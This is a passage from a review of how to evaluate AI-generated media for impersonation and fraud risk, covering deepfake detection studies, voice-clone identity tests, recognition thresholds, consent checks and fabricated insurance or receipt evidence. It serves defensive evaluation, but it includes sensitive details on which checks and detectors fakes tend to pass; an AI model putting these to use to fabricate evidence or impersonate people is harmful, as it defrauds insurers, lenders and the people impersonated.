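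The low score for Veo 3 in the same study comes from only two clips in each of the three themes, and the designers had picked these clips as the best of several attempts. The score could reflect that selection, unusually good clips or a real strength of the generator. *FakeParts* (2025) reports a much higher accuracy of 75.3% for 80 people, but its fakes included obvious changes of visual style. Clips from Veo 2 were among the harder ones to identify as fake.

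Preference ratings were a poor guide to how well the seven generators in *DF26* deceived participants. Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest rating, but participants recognized 76.5% of its clips as generated, the most for any generator. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating, but they recognized only 42.7% of the clips it made from text. Seven generators are too few to establish a general pattern. None of the four studies covers Gemini Omni.

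### When nobody mentions fakes

Participants in all these studies were asked to look for fakes, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. If so, the tests underestimate how often generated media goes unnoticed.

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested whether people notice a deepfake, using about 1,100 participants in the UK. One group watched five genuine videos of the actor Tom Cruise. A second group watched four of the same videos and a well-made deepfake. Neither group was warned, and afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. In the group that saw the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% in the other group.

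The comparison suggests that hardly anyone noticed the fake, although the first figure alone would make it look as if a third of viewers had. With about 360 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −8 to +6 points, so a few people in every hundred might still have noticed it. The result also comes from a single fake by a visual effects artist, and a typical generated clip might be easier to notice.

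A third group learned beforehand that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked just the fake, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that most people can't identify deepfakes even with a warning. This scoring is strict, because anyone who picked the fake and a genuine video counted as wrong, and nearly half of the group picked more than one video. Among those who picked just one, about 40% were right, twice the rate expected from guessing. The warning therefore seems to have helped people use some evidence that unwarned viewers ignored, but it also led many to suspect genuine videos.

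Eye movements suggest that viewers can miss a visible fault because they have no reason to look there. Shi and colleagues had participants first watch clips normally and describe them, then look for fakes. In one generated clip, a balloon bursts while a stick on the apparatus beside it turns into two. Participants looked mostly at the balloon when watching normally, but spread their attention more widely and looked more at the faulty apparatus when searching for fakes. The search always came second, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the difference.

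In *seeing is not believing*, a 2026 study of 100 people, participants who first watched clearly labelled AI videos reported more doubt about the authenticity of the human-made videos that followed. Early items in a detection test could have a similar effect on later ones, which is another reason to randomise their order.

Viewers who aren't warned about fakes still notice some of them. In their last experiment, Groh and colleagues showed people real and fake political speeches and asked only what came to mind. Some participants raised suspicions unprompted, and across all five experiments, people distinguished real from fake speeches better with sound and pictures than from text alone. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) used an indirect measure. Each of its 365 participants watched one version of an educational video, with a real or synthetic face and a real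 or synthetic voice, and rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was. Faults in the synthetic versions lowered these ratings. The synthetic versions dated from 2023 and had visible flaws, which may explain why people responded to them but not to the Tom Cruise deepfake.

A test that asks people to find polished fakes is likely to overestimate how often an unsuspecting viewer would notice them. Such a test is still better for comparing generators, because each participant can judge 20 or more items and the sensitivity measure d′ corrects for general suspicion. Participants who haven't been warned can be asked only once, because the question reveals the purpose of the test. Detecting a rise from 34% to 44% in the share of them who notice something odd would require about 370 people in each of two groups for a single fake.

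An evaluator with enough money should run both the warned and unwarned tests on the same material. The warned test is a better fit for claims about trained fraud investigators, because they are already looking for fakes. For a video in a social media feed, the unwarned result is more relevant, and the warned result gives a rough idea of how much a warning could help.

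## Testing impersonation of a particular person

To work as an impersonation, a realistic recording also needs *identity match*, meaning that people or recognition systems take the face or voice for a particular person's. A real recording of a stranger reading the executive's message is realistic but has no identity match.

Listeners on a bad telephone line may blame the connection for anything that seems odd, so a voice clone that sounds wrong through headphones may still pass as a voicemail. Testers should therefore measure realism and identity match separately, and measure both over the line the target would use.

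### Same person or different people

In the usual listening test, people hear two recordings and judge whether the same person is speaking in both. The test needs three kinds of pair: two real recordings of one person, a real recording and a clone of that person, and real recordings of two people with similar voices. The share of "same person" answers for the first kind is a ceiling for the clone, since people don't always recognise a stranger's voice from one recording to the next, and the share for the third kind is a floor.

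*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) ran this test with 304 listeners. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 volunteers with an ElevenLabs tool, using two recordings of each person. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, cloned with Cartesia's Sonic 3. The table gives the share of pairs that listeners attributed to one person.

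| Pair | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| Real recording and clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 11% | 26% |

The clones in the older study seem much better, but its listeners also found the real pairs much easier to judge. Its volunteers answered prompts through one web application, so their recordings probably sounded alike. Tang and Groh took their recordings from different interviews and podcasts, where the room, the microphone and the speaker's mood vary.

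A fairer comparison is how far the clones get from the floor to the ceiling:

(clone − different people) / (same person − different people)

This gives (83 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 81%, for the ElevenLabs clones and (59 − 26)/(69 − 26), or 77%, for the Cartesia ones. The two results are now close, though one study reports medians and the other averages, and the studies chose their similar voices differently. Neither set of clones matched its speakers as well as a second real recording did.

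An average also hides large differences between clones. For 26% of Tang and Groh's 400 clone pairs, compared with 17% of real pairs, most listeners thought they were hearing two people. Only about ten people judged each clone, so each clone's score is rough.

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single recordings were real or AI-generated. These listeners called 39% of the clones real, whereas the typical listener in the first test had accepted 83% as the same person. Reporting only one of these scores for the generator would be misleading. The listeners in the first test also had less reason to be suspicious, because nobody had told them that some voices might be artificial.

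The same company's tool produced much more realistic clones when given better material. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave it about four minutes of speech from each of 40 people. They also removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from both the real and cloned recordings. Fifty listeners called 58% of the clones human, compared with 62% of the real voices. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.1 both times, so listeners could barely tell clones from real voices. But Lavan and colleagues didn't ask listeners whether a clone sounded like the person it copied, and a telephone fraud wouldn't usually involve such clean recordings.

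Their study also shows how much judgments of real voices depend on the other voices in the test. Listeners called the real voices human 81% of the time when the artificial ones were ElevenLabs' generic voices, which don't copy a particular person. When clones replaced the generic voices, the figure for the same real recordings fell to 62%.

### Listeners who know the person

Most listeners in these studies did not know the speakers. Even when Tang and Groh used public figures, listeners failed to pick out the right name in 78% of trials. The fake voicemail from an executive goes to someone who talks to the executive every week, so these results may not show how well it would deceive that person.

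People who know a voice can judge a clone of it without a reference recording. A tester can play them one clip at a time, ask who is speaking, and accept "I don't know" as an answer. The clips should include clones, real recordings of the person, and recordings of other people who sound similar. The question shouldn't mention the person's name, because that would suggest the answer.

The few studies with familiar voices suggest that familiarity makes people more critical of a copy. For *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded pairs of people who knew each other and cloned their voices. 47 of these people and 47 strangers rated the clones and the real recordings. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, while people who knew the voices rated the clones lower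 or about the same. In a pilot study, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), participants responded faster to voices they knew but gave them lower similarity scores. Participants in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) often recognised whose voice had been cloned but still pointed out where the clone differed from the real voice.

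None of these results is an acceptance rate. Someone can hear that a friend sounds slightly odd and still have no doubt about who is calling. Friends are also better than strangers at recognising a voice across different recordings, so they may recognise a decent clone that strangers would reject. Strangers' scores could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a colleague would accept the clone.

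Mixing two voices in known proportions measures more precisely how much error a listener tolerates. The 21 participants in *VoiceMorph* (2025) stopped recognising their own voices at a morphing level of about 35%. The same method would work with friends and colleagues as listeners. People who know the executive might still accept a voice that is 20% someone else's, in which case a generator wouldn't need to copy the voice perfectly to deceive them.

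### Matching faces

In the equivalent test for faces, participants see a generated picture beside a real photograph and judge whether both show the same person. The real photograph must be one the generator did not receive, because otherwise a tool that simply copied it would get an excellent score. As with voices, the test also needs pairs of real photographs, some showing the same person on different days and others showing two people who look alike, because people often misjudge even real photographs of strangers.

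In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people couldn't tell real photographs of celebrities from pictures made with ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, including red-carpet shots. This is indirect evidence of a good likeness, since participants had a reason to reject a picture that didn't look like the star. If they had rejected many, though, the test wouldn't have shown whether the likeness or the picture quality was at fault. Celebrities may also be unusually easy to copy, so testing with pictures of a bank customer or an accounts manager would better show what a generator can do with a few reference pictures.

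### How a recognition system decides

Banks and phone makers use software to check that a voice or face belongs to the right person. The software turns each recording or picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what is distinctive about the speaker or face. It then compares the new list, b, with a stored one, a, usually by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

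The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. The system accepts the person if the similarity is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means the system accepts fewer of the wrong people (false acceptance) but rejects more of the right ones (false rejection). The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are the same.

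Suppose a tester makes four voice clones of each of 100 volunteers. The tester also has many real recordings of the volunteers and 10,000 pairs of recordings from different speakers. The results might look like this invented example:

| Threshold | Right person rejected | Wrong person accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1% | 8% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 3% | 3% | 82% |
| 0.60 | 8% | 0.5% | 65% |
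| 0.70 | 20% | 0.1% | 38% |

The equal error rate of 3% measures the recognition system, not the generator. A threshold of 0.50 is too low for a bank because it would let in 3% of strangers. If the bank allows one stranger in 200, the threshold is 0.60. At that threshold, 260 of the 400 clones pass, giving the generator a score of 65%, and 92% of the real customers' recordings pass.

The tester has to choose the threshold before looking at the clones. The same clones are accepted 90% of the time at the most lenient threshold and 38% at the strictest, so an acceptance rate means very little without the threshold. A false acceptance rate is the best way to state the threshold, since a similarity of 0.60 means different things in different systems. Setting the threshold also takes many pairs of different people. With 10,000 pairs, a false acceptance rate of 0.5% is based on 50 errors, but with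 400 pairs it is based on only two.

The 65% is less precise than a sample of 400 clones suggests, because some voices are easier to copy than others, so four clones of one person aren't four independent results. If the correlation between clones of the same person is 0.5, the 400 clones give about as much information as 160 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 72%. Repeated attempts are also correlated, since a voice that fails once is likely to fail again. If the system lets callers try three times, testers should therefore count how many of the 100 volunteers had at least one accepted clone among three.

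Face recognition works in the same way. In 2018, Pavel Korshunov and Sébastien Marcel tested two systems, VGG and Facenet, on face-swap videos. VGG accepted 85.6% of the fakes and Facenet accepted 95.0%. The researchers had swapped faces between people who already looked alike, which probably helped. The systems and the fakes are very old, but the test design is still good.

ASVspoof, a series of research challenges on fake speech, applies similar tests to defences. ASVspoof 5, from 2024, draws on about 2,000 speakers and 32 methods of generating attacks. In one of its two tracks, systems have to accept the right speaker and reject other people and synthetic copies. The main score for this track is a weighted sum of the three error rates, with weights based on how serious and how frequent the organisers assume each error to be.

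That weighted sum is useful for choosing a defence, but it depends on a guess about how often attacks happen. To evaluate a generator, testers should report the share of its voice copies that are accepted, first with speaker recognition alone and then with a detector of synthetic speech added. A fall from 65% to 5% would mean that most of the copies matched the target's voice closely enough to pass speaker recognition, but the detector flagged most of those as synthetic.

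### When people and machines disagree

Recognition software is cheaper than a panel of listeners, so evaluators may want to use it instead. Tang and Groh tested eleven speech models and found that the best, resemblyzer, explained 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' answers. It agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, while an individual listener agreed with the majority of the others on 73% on average. The software was therefore a fairly good substitute for one listener, but not for a panel.

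The best substitute for human listeners may not be the most accurate recognition system. Resemblyzer had an equal error rate of 12%, compared with under 2% for the four leading models, but it predicted listeners' answers at least as well as they did. The four models are better at identifying the true speaker, but that is a different task from predicting what people hear.

Tang and Groh also used the real recordings to work out how often listeners say "same" at each level of similarity, then applied the result to clones and mixed voices. For all eleven models, listeners accepted artificial voices with high similarity scores less often than the real recordings predicted. Software calibrated on real speech is therefore likely to overrate how good a clone sounds to people. Almost all the artificial voices came from one company, so the size of this bias may differ for other generators.

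Accents can also make listeners and similarity scores disagree. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less like the originals than clones of other speakers. Similarity scores showed no such gap once the researchers adjusted for how much each person's real speech varies. The clones were also easier to understand than the accented originals, which suggests that cloning had weakened the accent. A colleague might immediately notice this change even if a bank's software did not.

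Developers can train a generator to score well on a particular recognition model, just as they can train one to win votes, so testers should use at least two recognition systems, including one the developer is unlikely to have used in training.

### Live calls

In a live call, the other person can interrupt, ask something unexpected or request that the caller turn towards the window. The generator has to maintain the likeness throughout without a noticeable delay, and the fraudster can't discard a bad attempt. Fraudsters can imitate a voice during a call in two main ways. Voice conversion changes an operator's speech into the target's voice, almost in real time. With text-to-speech, a person or a language model supplies the words and the generator speaks them. Pasternak and colleagues cite documented cases of face-swapping during live calls, but their own participants judged recorded clips.

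Developers measure some of the skills involved. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model can answer speech in 320 milliseconds on average, which it describes as similar to human response time. GPT-Live, the company's 2026 voice model, can listen and speak at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) reports that, in conversations of five to ten minutes, people strongly preferred it to the previous model for turn-taking, interruptions and flow. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench, which covers pauses, interruptions and listeners' short "mhmm" sounds.

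These tests cover assistants that use ready-made voices. They show that delay and clumsy turn-taking are becoming less of an obstacle, but they don't measure whether anyone would mistake the speaker for a person they know.

The closest study to a live impersonation test is *It Really Worked!*, which staged scam calls to 14 people, in seven pairs of relatives or friends, with cloned familiar voices and trusted caller IDs. It analysed how people experienced the calls and responded, but the sample is too small for a useful success rate. People are often doing something else during real calls, and *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) found that a light memory task had no systematic effect on how well participants spotted fake voices. The study didn't test harder tasks or familiar speakers. There seems to be no published test that scores a generator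 on delay, interruptions, head movements and unscripted questions while it impersonates someone the other person knows.

Such a test is feasible. Consenting volunteers would supply their voices, and their friends would receive short calls of one of three kinds:

- the volunteer speaks normally;
- the volunteer speaks through a converter set to their own voice;
- an operator speaks through the same converter, with a page of notes about the volunteer.

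If friends accept fewer calls of the second kind than of the first, the converter's delay and distortion caused the drop, because the volunteer still has the right memories and turns of phrase. Any further drop in the third kind comes mainly from the operator. Without the second kind of call, a tester might blame the generator for an operator's mistake, such as forgetting the name of the volunteer's dog.

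The main obstacle is finding enough people, because each friend can take only one call before learning what the study is about. With 30 calls of each kind, the margin of error on the difference between two acceptance rates could be as large as 25 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 190 calls of each kind.

For video, face recognition software can score every frame while the person turns their head or passes a hand in front of their face. Testers should report the longest run of rejected frames as well as the average. A one-minute call at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, and software that accepts 98% of them rejects 36. Viewers might not notice 36 bad frames scattered through the call, but if the frames are consecutive, the failure lasts more than a second, probably while the caller is turned to the side.

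### What voice developers report

While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI found rare cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. The company allowed only a few preset voices and added a classifier that stops the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset.

The GPT-4o card reports a recall of 1.0 for this classifier, so it caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests. Its precision was 0.96 in English, so about 4% of the conversations it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI doesn't say how many deviations it tested. If it tested 300, the true miss rate is probably below 1%, but if it tested only 30, the rate could be as high as 10%. The test also doesn't show how closely GPT-4o could imitate someone if the classifier were off.

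OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) reports that red-teamers tested impersonation on the model without the product's outer safeguards. OpenAI lists voice cloning and impersonation among the areas where the model complied with its policy "by default". The card doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate. Its tables cover subjects such as self-harm, sexual content and illicit behaviour, but not impersonation.

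Compliance by default could mean that the model refused to imitate people or that it tried and did it badly. Refusal would come from training and might disappear in a later version, while poor imitation would reflect a limit on capability. Playing the red-teamers' recordings to people who know the imitated voices would help to show which happened.

GPT-Live uses preset voices in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it has safeguards against imitating real people. Businesses that use the model in their own products can apply for a custom voice through OpenAI's sales team. A test of the ChatGPT app wouldn't cover custom voices. OpenAI has published a separate card for a later version, GPT-Live-1.1, so the July findings don't necessarily apply to that version.

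### Consent checks at cloning services

Some companies sell voice cloning, so the main safeguard is a check that the voice's owner has agreed. In January 2024, a phone call used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell American voters not to vote in a primary election. The call is thought to have reached tens of thousands of them. According to Barrington and colleagues, the man who made the recording was paid $150 and used ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month.

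In March 2025, the American organisation Consumer Reports published a review of six voice-cloning products. Four of the companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had consented. Users only had to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had additional steps. The companies may have changed their products since then.

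This kind of audit shows whether a check exists, but not how well it works. A check that compares a spoken consent statement with the voice sample, as Google's does, is a speaker recognition system and makes the same two kinds of error. An auditor with consenting volunteers could measure how often the service rejects people cloning their own voice and how often it accepts a statement from the wrong person. The second figure means little without the first, because a service that rejected everyone would never accept the wrong person.

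Consent checks at commercial services also don't affect people who run a cloning model on their own computers, as Pasternak and colleagues point out.

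## Testing fabricated evidence

A flawless fake photograph of a dented car can still fail as evidence, because the insurer knows which car it covers and can call the garage. A test of fabricated evidence therefore has to include the checks the recipient would make.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, review image generators and how institutions come to treat their output as proof. They argue that the risk depends on more than realism, because even a flawed picture can cause a serious mistake if the recipient trusts the sender or the website that displays it. In one of their examples, a fake payment screenshot causes a loss when an accounts team accepts it instead of checking the transaction records. If the team always checks the records, the quality of the screenshot hardly matters.

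They also argue that evaluators should test a generator's abilities together, in the context of the decision the fake is meant to influence. Readable text helps with an invoice, consistent details help with a series of photographs, and low prices allow many drafts. Testing these abilities separately doesn't show how often the complete fake would succeed. Suppose a generator's invoices, photographs and file details each pass an insurer's checks 80% of the time. The share of claims that pass all three checks would be 80% if the failures all occur in the same claims, but only 40% if each occurs in a different claim.

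The argument is sound, but it rests more on cases and reasoning than on measurement. Wu and colleagues drew on developers' product descriptions, news reports, regulations and other researchers' studies up to 1 October 2026, and ran no experiments themselves. In one case, Google added an image generator to Google Earth in July 2026 and withdrew it within a day, after misleading reconstructions from the trusted mapping service spread. In another, the Chinese authorities detained someone who had published a video of an invented bridge collapse, even though the post carried an AI label. Such cases show that context can add weight to a fake, but they don't measure how much. Wu and colleagues accept this limit and decline to calculate an overall risk score, because nobody has agreed on shared tasks or on how much each factor should count.

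### What a recipient can check

The first things to check in a fabricated document are its text and layout. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 300 real receipts with 935 generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote the text, and GPT-Image-1, which made the picture. Many of the generated receipts looked plausible but contained sums that didn't add up. Claude Sonnet 4, one of five AI models that judged the receipts, reported a wrong sum in 97% of the generated ones. Grok 4 reported wrong sums almost as often, but it also called 90% of the real receipts fake.

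A recipient can also compare the item with known facts. Some of the generated receipts gave the shop's address as "Anytown, USA". Wu and colleagues point out that newer generators can search the web and add a real street sign or company logo. Correct background details are therefore now weaker evidence that an event took place.

Checking whether several submitted items agree with one another is a weaker test for photographs than it used to be. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five people consistent across pictures, so matching photographs may all have been generated from the same reference material. In that case, their agreement corroborates very little.

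A file may record a date, a device or a history of edits. A valid C2PA label can show how someone produced the file, but not whether the event it depicts happened. Many genuine files lose this data when people forward or screenshot them.

Finally, the recipient can check with a source they already trust, such as the bank that supposedly issued a statement. This check doesn't depend on the picture, so better image generators don't make it easier to pass.

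### A scoring sheet for one claim

Testers can score fabricated evidence on these five properties. Suppose a tester uses a generator to prepare an insurance claim for a dented car door, with three photographs and a repair invoice. The results might look like this.

| Property | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text and layout | Is the invoice readable, and do the parts, labour and tax add up? | Pass |
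| Known facts | Does the car match the policy, and does the garage exist? | Pass |
| Agreement between items | Do the photographs and the invoice describe the same damage? | Fail: the photographs show a rear door, but the invoice is for a front door |
| File data | Do the dates and devices fit the customer's account? | No result: the insurer's website removes this data |
| Trusted source | Does the garage confirm the invoice when the insurer calls a number from a public register? | Fail: the garage has no record of the repair |

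A score of two passes out of five would be misleading, because one call to the garage is enough to expose the fabrication. The chance of deceiving the insurer depends on how often it makes each check. Suppose its staff always make the first two checks, compare the items in half of all claims and call the garage about one claim in ten. If they choose those claims at random and never overlook a fault when they check, the insurer pays this claim 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time.

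"No result" needs its own category. Counting it as a pass would give the generator credit for something the insurer's website did.

The tester should also complete the sheet for matched real claims, using volunteers whose cars have real dents and garages that agree to take part. Real claims can fail checks too, because honest customers misremember dates and garages mistype invoices. If 60% of generated claims and 50% of real ones fail a check, it is almost useless to the insurer, even though it stops most of the fakes. Scoring perhaps 100 claims of each kind would show which checks separate the two groups and which mainly cause trouble for honest customers.

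### Testing the people who receive the material

Checks also work only if someone does them. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers in 47 genuine documents from one consenting person, producing 134 altered files for three fictitious loan applicants. Three experienced loan reviewers each examined one applicant's files. They knew the work was for research but didn't know the documents were altered.

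Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) contained a concern that the researchers could trace to an alteration. All 14 were about mismatched numbers. Reviewers reported the mismatch in 9 of the 23 cases where it was within a single file, but in only 5 of the 78 where they had to compare files to find it. They also criticised the appearance of seven savings statements, but the genuine originals had the same shading and layout. Nobody mentioned that the original owner's name was still in the bookmarks of some payslips, although the reviewers' software may not have displayed it.

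The 10.6% rate is per file, but a lender decides on a whole application. If each file in a 44-file application independently had a 10.6% chance of raising a justified concern, fewer than one application in 100 would raise none. But the judgements were not independent, because the same numbers appeared in many files. Three applications are also far too few to estimate a rate. The study included no unaltered documents, so it doesn't show how often the reviewers would have doubted an honest applicant. Its authors work for Scam.ai, which sells software for detecting document fraud.

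People who handle expense claims disagree about how good the fakes are. An article from ICAEW, a British accountancy body, quotes one interviewee who has "yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". Schneier's *Faking Receipts with AI* quotes a Financial Times report that most of the more realistic fakes are too convincing for human reviewers to detect. Neither statement is a measurement, because reviewers can't count the fakes they accepted and the newspaper saw examples that expense management companies had selected.

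An experiment in medicine has a better design because it tests the same professionals before and after warning them about fakes. Wu and colleagues describe how Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists a mix of real and generated X-rays. Before the radiologists knew the study's purpose, 41% of them spontaneously identified the images made with ChatGPT as AI-generated. Once they knew that some images were fake, they judged 75% of the images correctly on average. But the radiologists judged only the images, whereas a hospital can also check whether one of its scanners recorded the examination.

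Claims handlers should get complete claims in their usual software, with the policy records, a telephone and a normal workload. Testers have to answer the phone as the garage for the generated claims, because calling the garage is the most decisive check. They should record whether the handler pays, asks for more information or refuses, and which check settled the decision.

Fact-checkers need web search, archives and a way to reach the supposed source. For example, they may recognize a fake newspaper front page as soon as they open that day's edition. How long they take to reach a correct verdict also matters, because a picture can spread widely while people are still checking it.

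Document examiners usually want the original file and genuine specimens for comparison, and tests should allow them to answer "inconclusive". In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several families of image generators and found that they imitated the surface appearance of identity documents but failed to reproduce their structural and forensic features. Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries that would pass a forensic examination. A clerk who sees only a phone picture of a card is much easier to fool, so testers should report results for examiners and clerks separately.

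Testers can study document forgery without forging real passports. In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) used invented identity cards that resemble real ones as the genuine items. They printed the cards, captured them with three different devices, and then made digitally manipulated versions for detectors to find.

### Numbers for people and software

Larger benchmarks usually leave out the telephone and the policy records and test only whether generated images can be identified. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used the kinds of photographs people submit in small disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 pictures from six generators, then tested 136 members of the public and four AI models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TextRich*, ran five detectors on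 about 12,000 text-heavy images, including receipts, tables and screenshots. About half were real, and the rest came from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

| Study | Who or what judged | Fakes caught | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 136 members of the public | 65% | 36% |
| Tan and colleagues | Four AI models, on average | 44% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 people | 77% | 12% |
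| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 11% | 2% |
| Wang and colleagues | NPR, the best of five detectors | 81% | 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | The other four detectors | 8–17% | 1–6% |

Zhang and colleagues had 30 participants rate the visual realism of receipts from 1 to 5, and counted scores of 3 or less as "fake". They never asked participants whether a receipt was fake. The median rating took 14 seconds, which is probably realistic for a busy expenses clerk but too short to add up ten prices.

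The public did worst on pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, correctly calling 48.5% of them fake. Tan and colleagues call this indistinguishable from chance, but participants called only 36% of the real photographs fake, so they did slightly better than chance at telling the two apart (d′ was about 0.3). The fastest fifth of answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%, most likely because people spent longer on the difficult pictures.

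In 800 judgements of real photographs, the four AI models never labelled one as fake, but they identified only 6% of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image as fake. An insurer could therefore take a "fake" label from one of these models seriously, but a "real" label would be almost no evidence that a picture is genuine.

The accuracy of specialised detectors also varies greatly from one generator to another. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on generated and edited documents. The best averaged 70.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 99.5% on documents that Seedream 4.5 generated from scratch, but 51.2% on those from GPT-Image-2. When Nano Banana 2 had changed details such as dates or amounts in photographs of real documents, all nine detectors scored between 45% and 55%.

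Detectors seem to have more trouble with documents than with other photographs. Fu and colleagues ran the same generators on both kinds of image and set each detector to accept 95% of real images. The strongest detector caught 73% of the generated everyday photographs and 59% of the generated documents. Large blank areas contain little that a detector can use, and the useful traces tend to be concentrated around the text. A detector that the researchers trained on documents scored an average of 85.3% across the whole benchmark, but only 60.6% on Nano Banana 2's edits.

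Some results are much better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy for its own detector on a set of GPT-Image-2 pictures. The NPR detector also did well on that generator in the study by Wang and colleagues, but it was highly sensitive to JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded pictures. To find out whether an insurer's software would catch a fake invoice, an evaluator therefore has to test it on invoices that have gone through the insurer's own upload page.

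### Genuine footage with false parts

A fake video can consist mostly of real footage. *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* (Dupré, October 2026) described TikTok videos in which police officers appeared to kiss and grope people they were arresting. Copyleaks, which sells AI-detection software, found the videos. Their makers altered footage of actual arrests, some of it apparently from reality television, and placed the altered clip before a longer video of the arrest.

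Such a video would pass many of the usual checks, because the officers and the people they arrested exist and the arrest took place. Because the video is only partly real, testers should ask viewers about the disputed event rather than whether the video is real. One group would watch the altered version and another the original, and both would say whether the officer kissed the woman. The difference between the groups' answers would measure the effect of the alteration.

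Testers can film actors instead of using the arrest videos, and change something harmless, such as whether one person hands another an envelope. It is also worth measuring whether viewers can point to the altered part and whether fact-checkers can find the original. Finding the original would expose the change, so altered television footage may be easier to disprove than an invented scene that looks equally real. But fact-checkers may be unable to find the original of a video shot on a private phone.

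Wu and colleagues extend the category to mixtures of real and false material, such as a genuine contract in a staged scene or an unaltered screenshot with a false caption. The captioned screenshot requires no generator.

### What a court requires

Courts use different standards for admitting evidence and for deciding a case. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a photograph must produce enough support for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from a witness that the photograph shows the damage accurately is often enough. The jury then decides how much to believe. In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof must show that its account is more likely true than not. A mediocre fake supported by a lying witness could therefore be admitted but fail to convince the jury.

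In 2025, the committee that drafts these rules considered a stricter procedure for suspected AI fakes. The opponent would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated the item. The party offering it would then have to prove that it was more likely genuine than not. The committee held this draft in reserve. It did advance another proposal, Rule 707, but that rule is aimed at evidence that a party openly presents as machine output, not at disguised fakes.

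In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield (2025), a California state court rejected an AI-generated video that purported to show a real witness, and imposed sanctions for submitting it. Tan and colleagues describe this as one of the earliest documented cases. It shows that a court can catch a fake, but court records can't be used to count the fakes that courts miss, because those are recorded as genuine.

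An experiment with judges could estimate that. Each judge would read a short case file containing either a real photograph or a generated one, with the same sworn statement supporting it, and decide whether to admit the photograph under either the existing standard or the stricter draft. If judges applying the existing standard admitted 90% of the real photographs and 85% of the generated ones, that standard would be filtering out very few fakes. Testers should ask separately whether the judge believes the photograph is real, since a judge can properly admit it and leave the doubts to the jury.

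An opinion based on looking at a picture is weak evidence under any of these standards. In the study by Tan and colleagues, people called generated pictures fake 1.8 times as often as they called real ones fake. If a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a photograph is fake, one person's opinion that it is fake should raise that to about 17%, still far below "more likely than not".

### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

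The opposite error, judging real evidence to be AI-generated, harms honest people. Tan and colleagues found it in every category of evidence. Participants judged 38% of the real photographs of car damage and 51% of the real receipts to be AI-generated. They correctly identified 71% of the generated receipts, but the implied d′ for receipts is only about 0.5, the lowest of the ten categories.

Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues rejected only 12% of real receipts. The difference may come partly from the receipts, but the question participants were asked also matters. Tan and colleagues told people that some pictures might be AI-generated and asked them to decide which were, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked only for ratings of realism. If Zhang and colleagues had also counted a score of 4 out of 5 as "fake", the share of rejected real receipts would have been 31%.

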